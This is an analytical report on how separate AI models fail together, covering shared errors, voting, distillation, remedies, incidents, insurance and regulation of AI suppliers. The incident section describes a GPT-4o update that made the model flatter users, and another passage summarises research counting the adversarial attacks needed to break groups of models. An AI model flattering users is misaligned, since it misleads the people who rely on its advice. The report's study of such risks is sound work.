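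Two models accepted the same false claim only slightly more often when they came from the same family (9.8% of false claims) than when they came from different families (8.9%). With another kind of probe, models from different families had a lower correlation between their errors (ρ) but accepted slightly more of the same false claims, 8.9% compared with 8.4%. This is because the rate of joint errors depends on the models' accuracy as well as on ρ. Suppose two models each wrongly accept 20% of false claims. They both accept the same one 9.8% of the time if ρ is 0.36 and 8.2% of the time if it is 0.26. But if ρ is 0.26 and the model from the other family wrongly accepts 25%, the joint rate is 9.5%.

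Correlation matters more when failures are rare. If each model fails 1% of the time, two independent models would both fail only once in 10,000 cases, so nearly all joint failures come from correlation. Lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 would remove about 27% of joint failures. A modest difference between families could therefore prevent a larger share of joint failures when faults are rare than it did in this experiment, if the same correlations apply to rare faults.

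In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people independently wrote the same missile-defence program. This time, AI agents wrote the program in three languages, using 23 models and five coding tools. Forty-eight programs passed an initial screen of 200 tests. The researchers then ran each of these on a million random inputs, and 27 never failed.

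For each pair of programs that both failed at least once, Ron and colleagues calculated φ, which is ρ for that pair. Among pairs written with the same coding tool, 65% failed on exactly the same inputs, giving a ρ of 1, compared with 55% of pairs written with different tools. Four of the tools ran only models from the company that made them, so this is also a rough comparison between companies. Each combination of tool, model and language produced only one program, so the experiment can't show how much repeated attempts by the same model would vary.

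### Models from different companies

Even models with no known connection share many errors. In Kim and colleagues' data, when two models of average accuracy from different companies both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 40% of the time on the first set of questions, compared with 13% for random guessing, and 60% of the time on the second set, compared with 33%. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two.

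Asking a second model helps less when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote didn't always select that answer.

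Mixing models helped in Nogueira and colleagues' programming study, though less than it would have if the models' failures had been independent. Votes that included at least two different models achieved 44% of the possible gain, compared with about a quarter for votes within one model. Across all combinations, average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The least similar pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, had a ρ of about 0.27, and votes of five programs drawn from them achieved 69% of the possible gain. No combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which had a reliability of 0.98 on its own and 0.97 in its best pairing.

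Ron and colleagues had more success with voting. On 429 inputs, at least two of their 48 programs failed, compared with about 115 such inputs expected if the programs had failed independently. Letting three programs vote still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group of three only 419 times, because voting removes mistakes that only one of the three programs makes.

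A single shared mistake would account for nearly all the remaining failures. Many programs computed the circle that passes through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle that encloses them. Suppose 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. At least two of those 18 appear in 31% of all possible groups of three, where they outvote any correct program. This gives an average of 131 failures per group, which matches what the researchers found. In the experiment, 18 programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times.

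Some researchers divide the number of joint failures by the number expected if failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes this ratio for AI systems that write and check software. For two models with the same failure rate *p*, the ratio equals 1 + ρ(1 − *p*)/*p*, where ρ is the correlation between their failures. A ρ of 0.05 gives a ratio of 1.2 if each model fails 20% of the time, but about 6 if each fails 1% of the time. A high ratio can mean strong correlation or merely rare failures, so ratios from different experiments are hard to compare.

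Models from different companies can also use an irrelevant detail in the same way. On Ezaki and colleagues' participation task, GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini models made the same choice for 91% to 95% of identifiers, whereas independent choices would have matched for 53%. Two answers from the same model agreed 78% to 92% of the time. The researchers didn't plan this comparison in advance or test mixed groups, but it suggests that replacing some copies with another company's model might not have made a group's choices independent.

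Developers can make separate models more alike by training them on the outputs of the same stronger model, a practice called distillation. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many different attacks it takes to break every model in a group. One attack is enough if all the models share a weakness, but if no two share one, each model requires a separate attack. This number has no fixed relation to ρ, because an attacker chooses the inputs instead of drawing them at random.

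For eight models from five companies, the average fell from 5.4 attacks to 4.1 after training on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after further training on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. In a group of ten small models, a similar measure fell by 15% while the resistance of individual models fell by 5%. Some of the decline came from the models becoming weaker, but most seems to have come from their weaknesses becoming more alike.

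### Do more capable models fail more alike?

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even if they came from different companies. On the set of questions that 71 models answered, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often, while sharing a company added only 2 points. On the larger set, the same difference in accuracy added about 5 points, less than a shared company or architecture did. Goel and colleagues also found in 2025 that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues report that Goel's measure adjusts for accuracy and accounts for the probability each model assigns to every answer.

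*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* found a similar pattern in trading decisions. Seven models each responded to 64 market scenarios. For each model, the researchers removed the part of its trades explained by a simple response to the gap between price and value, then correlated the unexplained parts across models. Pairs that scored higher on general ability tests had higher correlations, while coming from the same company made no detectable difference. The correlated part made up about 48% of the variance in a single model's unexplained trades, equivalent to a ρ of 0.48. At that level, the average unexplained trade of a large group of different models would vary about as much as the average of two independent ones.

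The 21 pairs came from only seven models, each appearing in six pairs, so these results are weaker than they look. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven include only three pairs from the same company, too few to test well whether sharing a company matters. Single trades would also probably be less correlated, because the researchers averaged five responses per scenario, which removes some random variation.

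Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite in programming. Stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, although programs by the same strong model still failed in much the same ways. Weaker models often made the same simple errors. In one problem, 254 programs used a method that was too slow for large inputs, and four models wrote 209 of them. The strongest models avoided this mistake. The study didn't include the largest models available.

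The kind of task may explain the disagreement. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, and one may be plausible enough to mislead every capable model, whereas a program can be wrong in many more ways. Errors in the answer key could also exaggerate the effect of capability, since good models would all give the correct answer and be marked wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in its sample missed. Some of these may be hard, but a faulty key would produce the same pattern.

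Higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean more joint failures. Two weak models that are each wrong half the time, with a ρ of 0.2, are both wrong on 30% of questions. Two strong models that are each wrong 10% of the time, with a ρ of 0.5, are both wrong on only 5.5%. People who switch to the stronger models would see fewer joint failures, but they might trust those models with more serious decisions.

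### Ways of making failures less alike

Supplying randomness from outside worked better than asking a model to produce it. When Ezaki and colleagues gave each copy its own random number, all three models they tested participated exactly when the number was below a third, in all 768 cases. In the request-review task, four models followed a supplied random number in 383 of 384 cases. Telling the models not to use any information in the request worked worse, because they then selected nothing for review.

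Giving each copy a private identifier alongside the shared one also made choices nearly independent, because each copy used its own. These remedies may not work everywhere. In Chong and colleagues' crowding game, few choices followed the private random numbers. The remedies suit decisions that ought to vary between copies, such as which records to audit, but a random number can't correct a false belief about how two drugs interact.

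*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) tested a wider range of remedies in a simulated stock market. AI advisers managed clients' money, and one provider served about 80% of clients. Many advisers followed automatic safety rules, such as selling shares when prices became volatile or losses passed a limit. Kohli measured how far the advisers' own trading pushed the market down over five days in the worst 1% of cases.

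| Change to the advisers | Effect on the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular providers instead of one dominant one | No detectable change |
| Advice tailored more closely to each client | 3% to 6% larger |
| Random noise added to each adviser's view | Between no change and 12% larger |
| Sales spread over two to ten days | 10% to 36% smaller |
| Safety rules that differ between clients | 43% to 52% smaller |
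| A cap on advisers' trading when it surges | 27% to 59% smaller |
| Slower sales, varied rules and a cap together | 63% smaller |

The market as a whole fell when many advisers' safety rules made them sell at the same time. Using more providers didn't help because differences in their advice mostly moved money from one stock to another. Varying the safety rules and slowing down sales directly addressed the simultaneous selling, at no measurable cost to clients. Adding noise caused extra trading that cost clients up to 2.3% a year.

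Variety among providers limited the damage from a fault in one provider's model, but not from shared information or shared rules. When Kohli gave the dominant provider's advisers a false pessimistic view for five days, the market fell by up to 1.05%. With ten equal providers, a similar fault in one of them caused a fall of only 0.19%. When the false view reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% or 1.3%, however the clients were divided. The combined measures cut that fall roughly in half.

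These advisers were simple rule-based programs, not language models. Kohli took the main correlation between providers, 0.48, from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, so the simulation doesn't provide separate evidence that real models are that alike. It also leaves out professional traders who might notice the advisers' behaviour and trade against it. Their trades could make the falls smaller or larger.

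### From common errors to rare disasters

Most of these experiments measure frequent mistakes that harm nobody. A wrong exam answer has no knock-on effects, such as overloading a hospital, and nobody repairs the models during a test after the first few failures. The simulated markets do include knock-on effects, but much simpler ones than real markets have. The measured correlations therefore show that models share errors, but not how often a fault would harm a large part of the population.

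Failures on unusual inputs might be more alike than failures on ordinary inputs. In the programming study, the average Z-score rose from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. Most of that increase is because there were about twice as many edge-case tests, which raises the Z-score even if ρ stays the same. Converting the Z-scores to ρ gives a rise from about 0.68 to about 0.77. A tester thought of these edge cases in advance, so the results may not apply to situations nobody anticipated.

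Ordinary tests can easily miss rare shared faults. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing all 200 tests in Ron and colleagues' screen. They found the shared circle mistake only because they ran a million more. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a million cases, a tester would need about three million independent tests. Tests drawn from the wrong situations might never reveal it.

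Real use provides far more cases than any laboratory test, but the correct answers are usually unknown. As a partial solution, Gorbett and colleagues propose asking two models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is false. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in writing were false, and the check could prove that at least 11% were. It can't detect an error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. A flaw that training has built firmly into a model's weights could well produce such errors.

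## What incidents and the insurance market show so far

Several incidents have already affected large numbers of AI users at once. Of the four cases in the table, the GPT-4o and Claude faults made models behave badly, while the outage and the government order made models unavailable.

| Incident | Cause | Reach | Duration | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | A new training signal based on users' ratings | ChatGPT users, then about 500 million a week | About four days | OpenAI restored the previous version |
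| Claude faults, August–September 2025 | Three errors in the systems that run the models | Up to 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour | Several weeks | Anthropic corrected the routing and reversed two other changes |
| OpenAI outage, December 2024 | New monitoring software overloaded the system that controls the servers | All OpenAI services | Over four hours | Engineers regained control and removed the software |
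| Withdrawal of Anthropic's two most advanced models, June 2026 | A US government order | Users of those two models | 19 days | The models returned on 1 July |

### Wrong behaviour and lost service

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that its GPT-4o update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. A staged rollout can catch only the faults that somebody measures, and in this one OpenAI measured whether users liked the answers.

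OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to reverse it on 28 April, after three days rather than the week given in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Nobody has published a count of the people who acted on bad advice during that time, so the number of users harmed is much less well known than the number exposed.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces faulty Claude responses in August 2025 to errors in the surrounding systems rather than in the model's weights. These errors sent some requests to the wrong servers and put stray Thai or Chinese characters in some answers to English questions. The routing error began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change on 29 August made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of those requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code,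 Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Users whose requests went to a wrong server were likely to have later requests sent there too, so some fared much worse than others.

This was a shared fault with a correlation well below 1. It had a small reach in the first weeks, which limited the harm but made the fault harder to notice. Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the overlapping errors produced confusing reports. The company deployed a fix for the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the error began. Because the error was in the routing, even thorough testing of the weights before release would not have found it.

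OpenAI's report on its December 2024 outage describes a different failure of testing. Engineers had tried the new monitoring software on a small group of servers, but the problem appeared only in large groups. Stored copies of network addresses kept services working for about 20 minutes, which hid the damage while the rollout continued. When the engineers understood the cause, they couldn't easily remove the software because it had overloaded the system they needed to remove it. Quick repair is one of the main advantages of sharing a model, but a fault can also disable the tools needed for the repair.

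Government action, not a technical fault, caused the longest interruption in the table. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) recounts how the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw the two models on 12 June. Engineers could not have shortened the interruption, but customers with a backup from another company could switch to that backup.

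The best-known shared software failure of recent years did not involve AI, but it cost far more than any of these cases. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million devices. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, and thought cyber insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of that. AI agents that can delete files or move money could also cause damage that staff have to repair one case at a time.

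Security researchers have also found AI weaknesses that could have affected many customers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes one that could have leaked customer records from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce. Researchers rather than attackers found most of the documented weaknesses of this kind. These near misses are evidence that shared faults exist and that companies can sometimes fix them for everyone before they do harm.

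### Do people adopt the models' mistakes?

A shared model could also cause joint errors among people who consult it before making their own decisions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for this effect on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events.

Spiro first asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions that had already been settled. The error on each question was the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models, and Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a single noisy oracle.

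That conclusion is too strong, because every model's error is measured against the same outcome. Suppose half of all events happen, and two forecasters each toss their own coin to choose between forecasts of 30% and 70%. Their errors have a correlation of about 0.86, even though their forecasts are independent. Spiro contrasts the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research and may not be comparable. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common bias.

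Spiro tested whether people had absorbed the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched at the end of November 2022. The test compared the last human forecast before 1 November with the first one after 1 February 2023. Human forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but this was because both tended towards the right answer. After Spiro allowed for that, a gap of 10 percentage points between the models and the crowd was associated with a shift of only about 0.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 0.7), so the true effect may be zero.

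The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Spiro suggests repeating it with about 500 questions, but the reported figures imply that an 80% chance would require about 1,300. The timing is a more serious limitation. The second forecast came as little as two months after ChatGPT appeared, when few people had built it into their work and the three models in the study didn't yet exist. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to copy an AI model, since their average squared error was 0.084, about half that of the best model. The result is therefore weak evidence about people who now ask a model for advice on subjects they know little about.

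Spiro also compared the pattern of people's errors across five topics with the pattern of the models' errors. The correlation was 0.87 before ChatGPT and −0.28 afterwards, but with only five topics, either figure could easily be due to chance. If the earlier correlation is real, the models probably learned some common human mistakes from human writing. A million human advisers would then not be fully independent either, so replacing them with one model would add less correlation than the comparison between policies A and B suggests.

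### Why a shared model differs from a hurricane

Insurers already cover events that cause many claims at once, such as hurricanes, but *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* argues that their methods for hurricanes don't carry over to a shared AI model. A hurricane starts outside the insured businesses, and its physical intensity gives some indication of the damage. A change that makes a model invent facts when asked one kind of question has no outside trigger and no obvious measure of severity. The closest precedent the paper finds is a failure in widely used software, such as the SolarWinds compromise of 2020, in which attackers reached many organisations through a single supplier's updates.

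An insurer can balance houses in Florida with houses in Japan because no storm hits both. But customers in different countries and unrelated industries may all use the same AI model, so a portfolio that looks varied by the usual measures can still depend on one supplier.

Wrong answers differ most clearly from hurricanes. An insurance contract could refer to the start time and duration of an outage, or to the date of a government order. But if a model gives slightly worse advice for a month, there is no obvious moment at which the insurer should pay.

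The paper overstates two parts of its case. It assumes that every business using a failed model meets the conditions for a claim at the same time, but the Claude faults affected a minority of requests. It also calls the maximum loss unbounded, but policy limits cap what an insurer pays, even though the damage itself may be unbounded. An insurer that sells 1,000 policies with a limit of $25 million each can't owe more than $25 billion.

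That is still a lot of money to keep available. As with the pool of 10,000 users, holding enough to pay everyone at once would cost several times the expected claims. The paper therefore describes cost, as well as the lack of independence between claims, as an obstacle to private insurance.

A cheaper policy would pay less for losses caused by a failure at the company that supplies the model. If the limit for such losses were $1 million instead of $25 million, the insurer's largest joint loss would fall from $25 billion to $1 billion. Customers would still be well covered for their own isolated mistakes but would have little cover for the shared fault.

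### What insurers cover and exclude

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Insurers had taken a discernible position on 461 of the combinations. In public materials, they claimed to cover the threat in 243 of these and excluded it in 91. The other 127 were silent cover, in which a policy written without AI in mind neither clearly includes nor excludes the loss. The 243 figure is an upper bound because the study relied partly on marketing and didn't examine signed contracts.

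No product in the sample publicly offered cover for losses that accumulate across many customers of one model supplier. After such a failure, a single customer might still claim under an existing policy, and the outcome would depend on the policy's wording.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that silent cover made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. An insurer may therefore have agreed to pay for a shared fault without charging for it or knowing how much it would owe. The same fault could also lead to claims under several types of policy, such as cyber insurance for a data leak, professional liability for bad advice and directors' insurance when shareholders sue. Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, faced the problem of silent cover after the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, when businesses claimed for computer damage under policies that didn't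 mention it. Lloyd's then required its insurers to state whether property policies covered cyber losses.

Some insurers are now excluding AI from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the American market, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers could adopt from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, filed a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* counts 39 of the 55 threats as falling under Berkley's exclusion but only three under Verisk's, because Verisk's published wording names so few directly. A court that read "arising out of" broadly could apply Verisk's wording to many more.

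Other insurers are keeping the risk. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) cites a Reuters report from August that QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their cyber policies apply to AI and adding few exclusions. The two accounts are compatible, since the broadest exclusions apply to general liability and professional policies, while Reuters was describing cyber insurance.

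Insurers that sell explicit AI cover keep the amounts small. Armilla, a specialist firm, raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers $50 million. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes low limits and exclusions for large failures at model suppliers as blunt but effective ways to control joint losses. It recommends excluding such failures for now, in the hope that insurers can offer cover in the billions by 2030. This exclusion is hard to enforce without detailed logs, because the insurer has to show that the fault came from the supplier's model and not from the customer's instructions or software.

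Munich Re has taken a narrower approach since 2018. Its aiSure product backs an AI company's promise to its customers about how well a system will perform. Each promise has a limit, the premium rises with use, and regular reports could show that several systems are getting worse together. These features contain Munich Re's own exposure, but they don't provide a way to pay for a failure across the whole market.

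Insurers seem to cover risks they can measure more readily than those that occur most often. A companion study to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* matched the 55 threats with 3,054 publicly reported incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered a gradual decline in a model's performance, for which the study found no incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. But incident databases rely on public reports, and slow declines in quality are rarely reported, so some may have occurred without being recorded.

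### Warnings from companies with something to sell

In November 2026 Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI Resilience Challenge*, which warns that businesses using several AI suppliers may still fail together. It distinguishes concentration, in which many businesses depend on one supplier or machine, from correlation, in which separate systems make similar mistakes because they share data, design or ways of making decisions. According to Cueto, Zurich expects correlated failures to emerge gradually, as similar complaints, claims and lawsuits at businesses with no obvious connection.

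The report sorts AI risks into four zones, by how well people understand them and how far losses could spread:

- Limited losses with clear causes, which existing insurance can in principle cover.
- Losses with identifiable causes that could affect many companies at once.
- Errors that are hard to explain, or for which nobody is clearly liable.
- Systemic risks whose size and causes are almost impossible to determine in advance.

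A shared fault could move from one zone to another. The December 2024 outage belongs in the second zone because its cause became clear within hours. A bias that affects thousands of loan decisions might start in the third or fourth and move to the second once someone traces it to a particular update. Zurich recommends that companies map their dependencies beyond their direct suppliers and test whether they can override an AI system's decisions or operate without it.

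These warnings are based on judgement. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study identifies possible exposures but doesn't measure how often systemic failures occur or what they cost. The researchers interviewed 50 people, 36 of them Zurich executives. Zurich's guide, *How to navigate a safe AI transformation*, says correlated failures and dependence on a few suppliers are among the hardest risks to measure.

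Insurers have commercial reasons to draw attention to such risks. Worried customers are more likely to buy insurance, and a government that fears a catastrophe is more likely to take on the worst losses itself. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* discloses that its lead author works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance and maintains a safety standard that the report compares with competing standards. AIUC also produced the report's estimate that a lack of insurance could cost the American economy some $200 billion over a decade, by changing one number in an International Monetary Fund model.

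The warnings are also not all independent of each other. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* bases its argument about shared models on a remark by Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who told the Financial Times that an error by an AI supplier could create "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Kalinich also co-wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy* with employees of QBE, Anthropic and OpenAI, so agreement between the two papers adds little to the evidence in either.

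Insurers' coverage decisions are more informative than their publications, because an insurer that excludes AI gives up premiums it could have earned. But an exclusion can mean that the insurer expects large losses, fears that losses will coincide, or has no data. Zurich's report treats rising premiums, lower limits and new exclusions as possible early signs that AI risks are becoming unmanageable. Insurers can also make these changes because they are short of capital or want to avoid legal arguments, so the changes are weak evidence about the models themselves.

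Some insurers may be underestimating the danger. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* treats this as a serious mismatch. The mismatch may be smaller than it looks, because the surveys asked different questions about different businesses. A company that uses AI only to draft letters, for example, can manage its risk adequately without a system for governing agents.

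### Who would pay for a very large loss

Model suppliers already accept a little of the risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promise to cover some customers' costs from certain legal claims, such as copyright claims. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* predicts that these promises will stay narrow, because no supplier wants unlimited liability for everything its customers build. It predicts that customers will next spread their work over several suppliers, and that companies with similar uses of AI will then form mutual insurers, which would pay for ordinary losses themselves and buy protection against extreme ones.

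Larger pools and catastrophe bonds would come later. Investors in a catastrophe bond lose some or all of their money if a specified event occurs, and the insurer uses that money to pay claims. Nobody has agreed on what the event should be for AI. A bond that paid out when a supplier was offline for 12 hours would not have covered the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, because the model stayed online. A bond triggered by the withdrawal of an update would have paid out, even if the insurer had received no claims. A trigger based on total claims would match losses better, but investors would have to trust the insurer's records and wait for lawsuits to finish.

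Both papers describe a role for the state in covering the largest losses. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew cover for terrorism, which held up large construction projects and grounded aircraft until governments intervened. The United States then set up a scheme in which insurers and the government share the largest insured losses from terrorism. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that private insurers could absorb an AI catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain, but not a much larger one. It warns that an accident causing about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion if insurers then pulled out and businesses stopped adopting AI. The larger figure depends much more on how people react than on the accident, and the historical parallels behind it are loose.

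A state guarantee could also make accidents more likely. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* rates the danger of carelessness higher under a government scheme than under the five other options it compares, and recommends that insurers keep part of every loss. According to the paper, such a scheme is unlikely until a large joint loss forces governments to act.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* also suggests a mutual insurer for the developers of the most advanced models, based on those that cover nuclear power stations. Nuclear insurers employ engineers who inspect the plants, and the report says they judged the risk of accidents well as early as the 1970s, despite having very little data. A mutual with only a handful of members can't spread a loss widely. Its main benefit would be to give each developer a financial reason to want the others inspected, although competitors may be unwilling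 to let a shared insurer see their models.

### Rules for critical suppliers

Financial regulators have started to supervise the technology suppliers on which many banks depend. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts and allows European authorities to inspect suppliers they designate as critical. Their first list, from November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Britain has a similar regime, also in force since January 2025, under which the Treasury chooses which suppliers are covered.

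Registers can show regulators how many banks rely on the same company. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, nobody is systematically tracking this for AI agents. Registers are less useful for finding shared faults. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), European Central Bank research published in November found that AI can expose institutions to common risks even when they use it for different tasks, such as credit scoring and fraud detection. A bank might also buy software from a small company without realising that it runs on the same model as its competitor's software.

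The usual rules make each regulated firm responsible for the technology it uses. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that this fails when the firm can't know or control what the technology will do. The developer knows a model's weaknesses but not how a bank will use it, and the bank doesn't know those weaknesses. Companies between the two may alter the model, keep what they know confidential or create a risk without noticing. Some risks appear only when components from different companies interact.

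Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible, but give developers and intermediaries duties that match their knowledge and power to prevent harm. Microsoft, which supplies cloud services and AI products, funded the research. The argument is particularly strong when many firms share a fault. If 500 banks use one model, 500 separate checks may all miss the same flaw, and only the developer can correct the weights. A regulator that could question the developer directly would have to do so only once.

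Resilience rules deal mainly with interruptions, so a bank can pass a test of its backups while its main model makes bad lending decisions. Better reporting would help with that kind of failure. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents from high-risk uses of AI, but much of the information will go only to the authorities. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that governments require wider disclosure and set up a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting near misses, like the one in American aviation. It notes that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits, so insurers' own records can't fully replace public reports.

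### What the absence of a disaster can show

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that, as of mid-2026, attacks that could disrupt AI agents everywhere at once had appeared only as demonstrations, and none had caused a major loss. Failures arising from interactions among many agents hadn't caused catastrophic losses either. The paper attributes this partly to developers replacing much of their technology every few months, which gives a hidden weakness less time to build up damage than asbestos had.

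There has been no very large joint loss in the four years since ChatGPT brought these models to the public. If the chance of one had been 50% a year, there would have been only about a 6% chance of avoiding one for this long, which is strong evidence that such losses aren't routine. The record is much less useful for distinguishing between smaller risks. The chance of four years without such a loss is 96% if the annual risk is 1% and 66% if it is 10%, so the record is only about 1.5 times as likely under the lower risk.

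Even that treats the four years as equally informative, although the early years are poor evidence about the present risk. Business spending on the most advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025, and agents that can move money or change records are newer still. In 2023 a serious flaw would mostly have produced bad text for people to read, whereas the same flaw could now trigger payments or delete data before anyone reads the output.

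Some losses may also have gone unnoticed. A failing agent often keeps producing plausible results, many lawsuits end in private settlements, and others take years. If a model had made thousands of slightly unfair decisions in 2025, the claims might not have reached insurers yet, and those that had might look like unrelated disputes.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* says that its thesis would be weakened if a serious failure at a model supplier caused widespread losses without much disruption to the insurance market. The known outages don't meet this condition, because there is no sign that they caused widespread insured losses. The condition also becomes harder to interpret as more insurers exclude failures at model suppliers, because such a failure could then leave the insurance market undisturbed while customers bore all the losses.
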